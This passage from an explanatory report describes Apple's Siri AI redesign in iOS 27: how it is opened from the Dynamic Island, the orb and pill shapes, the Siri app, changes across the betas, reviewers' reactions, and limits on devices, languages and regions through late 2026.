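| Holds the side button | The Siri orb in the Dynamic Island | No text field yet | In the Island, and aloud unless the phone is in Silent mode |
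| Swipes down from the Island | A text field, then a panel of suggestions | "Search or ask" | In the same area at the top of the screen |
| Pulls down an answer | A longer conversation | "Ask Siri" | In the conversation |

### The cursor, the glow and the dark theme

Gurman's riskiest prediction in April was that a glowing cursor would appear beside the prompt, and in May he added that it would blink in the colours of the artwork. The hands-on accounts by Engadget, MacRumors, Jain and iDrop News describe the text field but don't mention its cursor. This omission isn't evidence against him, since a reporter with a few minutes on a demo device could easily overlook a cursor.

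IDC (2026), a market research firm, wrote four days after the keynote that the Island expanded to show prompts and "a glowing search state". This fits Gurman's forecast of light around the text fields, but the wording is also close to that of the leaks, so the analyst may have been repeating them. On the Mac, Engadget saw a glowing outline appear around a schedule when someone asked Siri to examine the screen. Apple had evidently kept glowing edges, though this one surrounded the schedule instead of the whole display.

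Hall's description of a "dark theme" and Engadget's of a black droplet both match Gurman's report in May that the interface would be dark. They don't show whether Apple had also made a light version, because a demonstration shows the software in whatever setting the presenter chose, and the Dynamic Island is black regardless of the setting.

### One request, from the swipe to the follow-up

Titi's demonstration in the keynote was about the football World Cup, which was about to begin. For someone who starts with a swipe, a request like his would go as follows:

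1. They swipe down from the Dynamic Island, and the text field opens with suggestions below it.
2. They enter Titi's question, "What's the schedule for opening weekend of the World Cup?" An animation plays while Siri looks for the answer on the web.
3. A short answer with the schedule appears at the top of the screen.
4. They pull down on the bottom of the answer. It opens into a conversation with much more information and an "Ask Siri" bar for the next question.
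5. They ask a follow-up. Titi said he was planning a party for the match between Brazil and Morocco and wanted typical dishes from both countries. Siri suggested some, with pictures.

Titi then asked about a dessert his daughter had recently mentioned. Siri searched his phone and put her message about coconut cookies into the conversation. It added the cookies to a menu and drafted a group chat invitation that he could edit before sending.

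Apple rehearses its keynotes, and its 2024 demonstration of Siri proved a poor guide to what worked. The evidence was better this time because Rockwell gave another demonstration at a press question-and-answer session, according to *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* (Tom's Guide, 2026). He asked Siri what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch, and it gathered the answer from separate text messages. He then asked which drinks would go with the food and swiped down to expand the window.

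Engadget's reporter also got to ask a question that Apple hadn't chosen, about how to travel from Portland, Maine, to Acadia National Park without driving. Siri recommended the bus and estimated that the trip would take four to six hours. Further down, the answer covered routes, advance booking and the free shuttle on the island. This matched what she had found in hours of searching.

### Why the orb is a pill on the iPhone

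Siri AI appears as a round orb in most places. According to MacRumors, these include the Siri app icon, Apple's promotional artwork for iOS 27, and the iPad, Mac and Vision Pro. On iPhones such as the iPhone 17 Pro, Apple stretches the orb sideways into a pill.

Siri is pill-shaped because any animation in the Dynamic Island has to hide the holes for the camera and sensors. MacRumors concluded that the current Island requires this shape, and 9to5Mac's *Siri AI hints at new iPhone 18 Pro design change* similarly said that Siri would probably look strange if it didn't fill the Island's full width. Both explanations are the writers' inferences, but they are good ones, because a narrow orb would leave the ends of the black pill sticking out on either side.

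Apple could have made a circle as wide as the Island, but it would have been very large. According to the leaker Ice Universe, whose figures MacRumors repeated, the Island on the iPhone 17 Pro is about 20.7 mm wide, and the one on the iPhone 18 Pro would be about 13.5 mm. The area of a circle is π/4 times the square of its width:

- 20.7 mm wide: π/4 × 20.7² ≈ 337 square millimetres
- 13.5 mm wide: π/4 × 13.5² ≈ 143 square millimetres

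A round orb on the iPhone 17 Pro would therefore cover well over twice as much of the screen as one on a phone with the narrower Island. One 9to5Mac reader also pointed out that a circle that wide would run off the top of the display.

9to5Mac treated the pill as near confirmation that the next iPhones would have a smaller Island and a round Siri. The same reader objected that these things might all be true without any of them hinting at the others. That seems right, because the current Island is enough to explain the pill, whatever phone Apple planned to sell next. 9to5Mac's argument has the same weakness as many readings of the conference artwork, because people already knew the rumour.

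The orb's colour matters more for the comparison with the artwork, but reporters disagreed about it. MacRumors reported "bright colors" in the bubble on the iPhone, while Engadget described "a more grayscale, monochrome color scheme" and a somewhat metallic orb. Apple's support page includes a picture for HomeView, its smart home display, with a text description that mentions "abstract colorful shapes and a metallic sphere", which partly matches both accounts.

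The two descriptions of the orb may differ because they are based on different devices or different moments of the animation. A glassy object can also pick up colour from whatever is behind it. In May, MacRumors reported Gurman's claim that Siri would share the faint colours of the Swift bird, and either description could count as a match. Engadget's description would have surprised anyone who expected the new Siri to be more colourful than the old one.

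### iPads, Macs and iPhones without an Island

iPads and Macs have no Dynamic Island, so Apple built Siri into Spotlight there. On an iPad, the user swipes down from the top centre, much as on an iPhone, and can also press the Search button on an attached keyboard. On a Mac, the way in is Command-Space, the usual shortcut for Spotlight.

Titi showed how this worked on a Mac by typing a question about turning a shed into a workshop. Spotlight recognised it as a question for Siri rather than a file name, and he pressed Return to start a conversation. The answer opened in a window that he could move and resize. He also selected three price quotes for sheds, opened the Control-click menu, and used a text field there to ask Siri to compare them. Siri put the comparison into a table.

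On the Vision Pro headset, Siri is a three-dimensional object that the wearer can place anywhere in the room. The wearer can start talking to Siri just by looking at it.

The iPhone 16e and 17e can run Siri AI, but they have a notch instead of a Dynamic Island. The new swipe didn't work on either phone when Jain tried it in the first beta. Engadget's *Everything announced at Apple's WWDC 2026 keynote* (2026) likewise reported that the new animation appears only on phones with a Dynamic Island. Owners of the 16e and 17e could still start Siri with their voice or the side button. According to Apple's support page, users can also open the "Search or ask" field by touching and holding a picture or some text and then tapping Ask Siri.

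Some phones have the opposite problem. They have an Island, but Siri AI won't run on them.

| iPhones that can run iOS 27 in June 2026 | Dynamic Island | Siri AI | What the owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Pro models, iPhone Air, and the 16 and 17 series except the 16e and 17e | Yes | Yes | The orb in the Island and the new swipe |
| 16e and 17e | No | Yes | Siri AI, but no swipe in the first beta |
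| 14 Pro models, 15 and 15 Plus | Yes | No | The older Siri |
| Other models from the iPhone 11 onwards | No | No | The older Siri |

Apple also listed iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, the iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip, the Vision Pro and recent Apple Watches. Watch support was due in a later beta. Siri's more expressive voices required even more powerful hardware, and the only iPhones that supported them were the iPhone Air and the 17 Pro models.

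Even on supported devices, Apple planned to launch Siri AI in English only. It said Siri AI would not be available at first on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, or on any device in China while it worked through regulatory requirements. An iPhone in the EU with Apple Intelligence turned on would therefore keep the edge glow that the redesign was meant to replace.

### The Siri app

The Siri app stores past conversations. Engadget saw a card for each one, showing a title such as "Dog Domestication Timeline", a time or date and sometimes a picture. The newest seemed to come first. Apple's software selects which exchanges to keep and leaves out one-off commands such as setting a timer. MacRumors reported that users could search the conversations and pin the ones they return to often.

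Accounts differ slightly on how the user gets from the Island to the app. Tom's Guide wrote that Rockwell's swipe took him straight into the app. Engadget wrote that the user first drags the answer down to enlarge it, then presses an icon with two arrows to open the app. iDrop News' *Meet Siri AI* also described the full chat appearing before the separate app. The enlarged chat probably looks so much like the app that Tom's Guide didn't distinguish between them.

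A year earlier, Federighi had told the same publication that Apple wasn't building a chatbot. In June he said that Siri was still "not a separate chatbot." He explained that Apple had debated how people should return to an old conversation, and had made the app because a Home Screen icon was the most natural place to look.

### What Apple said about the artwork

Nobody in the keynote connected the conference artwork with Siri or used the word "glow." Rockwell had the best opportunity when he referred to a "brand-new design," but he didn't mention the logo, the bird or any of the taglines. Apple's press release on Siri AI and Tom's Guide's account of the press session don't mention a connection either.

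The keynote included a joke about decoding Apple's marketing. Federighi read a rambling note from the marketing team that was supposed to contain the name of the next Mac operating system, and complained that he couldn't "crack this code". Greg Joswiak told him the name was Golden Gate. If Apple had wanted credit for hiding Siri in a glowing "26", it could easily have claimed it then.

Still, Apple's silence is weak evidence against a deliberate hint. Its captions for the 2025 and 2026 logos were bland too, and a company that likes people to speculate has little reason to explain its pictures afterwards. IDC called "All systems glow" a "tease" in its passage on Siri's new look, but that was an analyst's interpretation. Apple's later promotional artwork for iOS 27 shows the Siri orb, which none of the pictures from March to early June did.

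## Beta changes, the September release and reviews of the design

Siri's interface changed little during the three months Apple tested iOS 27 between the June keynote and the public release on September 14, 2026. In July's public beta, people still opened Siri in the ways Apple had shown at the keynote. The clearest visual change was a new icon for the Siri app.

### Changes during the betas

Apple introduced the new Siri icon in the fifth developer beta. Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Redesigns Siri Icon in iOS 27 Beta 5*, a news-agency story that credits The Verge, described it as fluid and transparent, much like "the dynamic Siri glow bubble" that appears when users call up the assistant. MacRumors had already described the app icon as one of Siri's round orbs in June, so Apple seems to have kept the symbol and only redrawn it.

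Apple redrew several other icons in the same beta. Safari got a brighter blue background and a sharper compass, Settings and the App Store got deeper translucency, and the Remote icon went from pure black to grey. The change to the Siri icon therefore looks like part of a general cleanup of Liquid Glass, not a sign that Apple was reconsidering Siri.

Reports differ on the new Siri's colours. After the keynote, some reporters described the orb as bright and others as nearly grey. Beebom Gadgets' *iOS 27 Leak Shows More Siri AI Animations Apple Didn't Demo* described a leaked animation, mainly in orange, pink, blue and purple, in which a two-ribbon logo rotates and pulses while Siri processes a request.

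MacRumors had seen almost the same colours in the Swift bird on Apple's May invitation. The old edge glow also had these colours, so they are weak evidence for Gurman's claim that the bird previewed the redesign. The animation may not have been meant for Siri. One commenter thought Apple might keep it for its writing tools and give Siri the orb.

With Siri AI turned on, the glow remained only in the orb, which Milan (2026), writing for the German site Apfelpatient, described as a swirling "pill-shaped light source". Testers on the waiting list still had the old glowing edge in the public beta, according to BGR's *How To Get Siri AI In The iOS 27 Public Beta*.

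PhoneArena's *Siri AI hands on*, written using a beta on an iPhone 15 Pro Max, reported that the prompt was still "Search or Ask" and appeared after a swipe from the centre of the screen.

Apple gave people more control over Liquid Glass. According to Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, moving a slider all the way to the right gave the system "a heavily tinted, solid look". Apple also added darker outlines around translucent menus and brighter reflections to help people tell the layers apart. These changes answered complaints about readability, but they applied to the whole system.

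It is less clear whether Apple ever gave Siri a light version, which Gurman said in May was missing "at least for now". iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Apple's full list of changes, includes the Liquid Glass slider but no light setting for Siri. This is only weak evidence that Apple never added one, because the list also omits the orb and the new swipe.

### What Apple released in September

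Apple announced the release date on September 9 at an event called "Surprise and shine", according to PhoneArena. This was another tagline about light, but Apple had already shown the new Siri three months earlier, so the tagline can't have been a hint at the redesign. Apple evidently uses this kind of pun even when it isn't hinting at a change to Siri.

Siri AI was still labelled a beta when Apple released it to the public, which PhoneArena took to mean that Apple was "still not quite done ironing out kinks". During the public beta, Engadget found that Siri could take several days after the upgrade to index everything on a phone, and that Apple suggested leaving the phone plugged in for longer to speed this up. Someone who swiped down to open Siri on the first evening could therefore have seen the finished panel but got poor results.

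The release also included Write with Siri, which drafts and edits text almost anywhere the user can type. Engadget reported that its button expands from the Dynamic Island, and considered this a significant improvement because people no longer had to switch between interfaces to polish a draft. In the Camera app, Siri got its own tab between the photo and panorama modes. Bloomberg's May renders had already shown a Siri mode there.

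### Did the pill become a circle?

In mid-June, several sites predicted that Siri would be round on the iPhone 18 Pro, because a smaller Dynamic Island would no longer force Apple to stretch the orb into a pill. 9to5Mac wrote that anyone who bought a new iPhone in the autumn would see Siri "as it was intended". Chawake (2026), in *iPhone 18 Pro's Dynamic Island might let Siri AI be a circle*, wrote that the pill wasn't what Apple intended. PhoneArena's *Siri AI may have confirmed a major iPhone 18 design change* said that Apple had designed the new Siri with the iPhone 18 Pro in mind.

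The rumour of a smaller Island was uncertain. PhoneArena noted that earlier reports had described face-recognition hardware under the screen, with only a camera hole visible on the left. One MacRumors reader, who wrote "I say it could become a square," seemed unconvinced by the evidence for a circle.

The prediction about the hardware was correct. Apple (2026) announced the iPhone 18 Pro with "a smaller and even more useful Dynamic Island" that can show three Live Activities at once. Live Activities are running updates that apps place in the Island, such as timers and sports scores.

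Apple didn't give the Island's width. 9to5Mac had expected it to be about 35% smaller, which agrees with the widths Ice Universe had leaked. Gizmodo's *iPhone 18 Pro and 18 Pro Max Hands-On* called it "almost half as small as before", which sounds like a bigger reduction but was a reporter's impression, not a measurement.

Apple's announcement confirms the smaller Island that led to the prediction of a circle, but it describes only what Siri AI can do on the new phones, not its shape. A smaller Island does make a circle easier to draw. If the leaked widths are right, a circle centred on the Island and just as wide would reach 6.75 mm above the Island's centre, compared with 10.35 mm on the iPhone 17 Pro, so less of it would risk running off the top of the screen. But Apple could just as easily use a shorter pill, which would cover less of what the user was looking at.

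After the phone went on sale, Ryan Christoffel, who wrote 9to5Mac's June prediction, chose a better view of two Live Activities as his favourite change to the Dynamic Island in *iPhone 18 Pro’s best Dynamic Island feature is one Apple barely mentioned* (Christoffel, 2026). His choice is weak evidence about the circle, since he was writing about a feature he thought Apple had given little attention.

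### Siri on the iPhone Duo

The iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, went on sale on October 23 with iOS 27.1. It has a 5.4-inch outer screen and a 7.6-inch inner screen. Apple's *iPhone Duo Technical Specifications* lists a Dynamic Island for both. According to Apple's announcement (2026), the Island sits vertically at the side of each screen and expands to show Live Activities and alerts.

Android Authority's *Apple's iPhone Duo has foldable UI tricks Android should have had first* (2026) reported that Apple had also moved the status bar, the dock and the navigation buttons to the right, within easier reach of one hand.

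On the open phone, people can have a conversation with Siri AI on one side of the screen while they look at something else on the other. On other iPhones, the answer opens at the top of the screen, over the app in use. The side-by-side layout suits questions about a page or photo, which can stay in view next to the answer.

Apple didn't say in its announcement where the orb first appears on the Duo or where the swipe begins. It tells users of other iPhones to swipe down from the Island, which makes less sense for a tall Island at the side. A sideways swipe would be the natural equivalent, but Apple may have kept the gesture at the top so that people wouldn't have to learn two gestures.

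The Duo's inner screen may have no permanent hole for the Island to cover. Its camera sits beneath the screen and stays hidden when it isn't in use, and owners unlock the phone with a fingerprint sensor in the side button. The usual explanation for Siri's shape, that it has to hide the holes in the display, may therefore not apply to this screen. If so, Apple kept the Island there because it was a useful place to put things, and could have drawn Siri in almost any shape.

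### What reviewers thought of the design

People who used the summer betas gave the most detailed judgements of the interface, and they disagreed about the swipe. Engadget's reviewer called it "a tidy piece of UI design" but found it "a bit cramped". The swipe added a third gesture to an edge already used for notifications and Control Center. The reviewer hoped that muscle memory would eventually solve this.

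Jain, by contrast, wrote that after a week the swipe had become one of his most-used features. He thought Apple should have brought search into every app much earlier, and he valued having it there more than Siri's new intelligence, which he also liked. He had left the iPhone for Android because of iOS 26 and said he might come back if Apple kept the gesture working well.

Engadget complained about opening the panel, while Jain liked what he could do once it was open. A week is a short test, and a former iPhone user had less of a habit to unlearn than someone who checked notifications with the same swipe every day.

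PhoneArena's *Siri just hijacked my favorite iPhone gesture* gave its writer's view, which was still undecided. A poll with the article had only 13 votes, too few to show what iPhone owners wanted. Cult of Mac wrote that Siri had taken "a huge chunk of real estate" along the top edge. People could keep the old gesture by leaving Siri AI off, but giving up the new assistant is a big sacrifice.

Siri's appearance drew less comment. The most popular of several reactions from MacRumors readers, with 15 votes, was that the floating bubble looked "less... friendly(?)" than the old design. Another reader, whose comment got seven votes, preferred the earlier glow. Engadget called Siri AI "practical but plain" in its headline, though the reviewer mainly meant that it had few remarkable features.

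Engadget's reviewer also found a small, easily fixed flaw in the Siri app. The app showed neither a thumbnail nor a confirmation after they uploaded a picture, so the feature looked broken even though it worked, and they kept uploading the same picture without getting a result.

Some reviewers liked the new Siri for reasons that had little to do with its appearance. Tom's Guide's *iOS 27 public beta hands-on preview* (2026) called iOS 27 "an absolute redemption arc". The writer liked that Siri could offer to create a calendar invitation from a conversation in Messages, or copy the hashtags from an Instagram post on the screen. In the car, he dictated notes about a vehicle he was testing. A few minutes later, Siri found the right note and added another detail.

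The reviewers' main complaint was that Siri worked best with Apple's own apps. Tom's Guide's writer couldn't use it to order from Dunkin' Donuts through DoorDash. Engadget's reviewer had to use Apple's Mail app instead of Gmail for Siri to find delivery messages. Jain did get Siri to pick out certain emails in Gmail, but he had the inbox open, so Siri could apparently read what was on the screen in an app whose contents it couldn't search.

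PhoneArena's hands-on article predicted that long-time iPhone users would love Siri AI and that others might find it fell a little short. Jain's experience partly supports this. He was delighted with how Siri understood his screen, but he had used similar features on his OnePlus phone for some time.

Some reviewers valued the Island at least as much for Live Activities, such as timers and scores, as for Siri. When the iPhone 18 Pro arrived, Gizmodo and Engadget's *iPhone 18 Pro hands-on* both welcomed the room for a third Live Activity, and Engadget thought the smaller Island looked neater. Christoffel's favourite feature also involved Live Activities.

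None of this is a test of how well the design works for disabled users. Apple's release notes list several accessibility features for other parts of the system. VoiceOver, which reads the screen aloud, can now answer questions about what is on it. Voice Control lets people operate the phone by describing what they see, such as "tap the gear", which could help with an unlabelled button like Siri's "+". Magnifier, which enlarges things in front of the camera, has a high-contrast interface.

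The swipe is a drawback for anyone with limited hand movement because it starts at the top of the screen, which is hard to reach on a large phone. The double tap it replaced was at the bottom. People can still use the side button or their voice, but neither opens the text field directly.

### Who couldn't see the new design

Some people had to wait for Siri AI even on a compatible phone. BGR's writer waited up to 72 hours after installing the first beta, and Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* reported waits from a few minutes to a few days. In September, Apple described Siri AI as "rolling out" with iOS 27, so some people might not have it on the first day.

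Siri AI still required at least an iPhone 15 Pro in September. Apple also excluded users under 13.

Apple eased the language restriction fastest. Siri AI worked only in English at the September release, and Apple promised French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for October. The first beta of iOS 27.2 began adding languages two days after the release, as Christoffel (2026) reported in *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages*. Siri AI was available in all five by October 26, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026).

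The first beta of iOS 27.3, in early November, added four languages, including Traditional Chinese, for a total of ten, according to DoNews' *iOS 27.3 Beta上线* (2026). The article carries a notice that an AI model wrote it, but its total is consistent with the six languages Apple already supported.

Traditional Chinese didn't bring Siri AI to mainland China. DoNews reported that the feature was still unavailable on iPhones sold there.

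Apple withheld Siri AI from the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch in the European Union, but didn't list the Mac among the affected devices. BGR attributed the decision to the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology companies to open parts of their systems to competitors. Apple said it was looking for a solution that would protect users' privacy and security. AppleInsider reported that EU users were still waiting on October 26, and Engadget warned that changing the phone's settings wouldn't get around the restriction. EU buyers of the iPhone 18 Pro therefore got the smaller Dynamic Island but not the new Siri that appears in it.

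The 27.3 betas also began to address the reviewers' complaint about apps. Hardy (2026) reported on November 3, in *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta*, that developers could start connecting their apps to Siri AI. Users would notice the difference only after developers had connected their apps and Apple had released the update.

The second beta, released on November 17, let Siri use Health data and the full text of a web page in Safari, according to *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026). It also introduced daily limits on AI use that depend on the user's plan for iCloud+, Apple's paid storage subscription. Apple had warned in September that it would limit daily use of Siri AI and later charge for expanded access.
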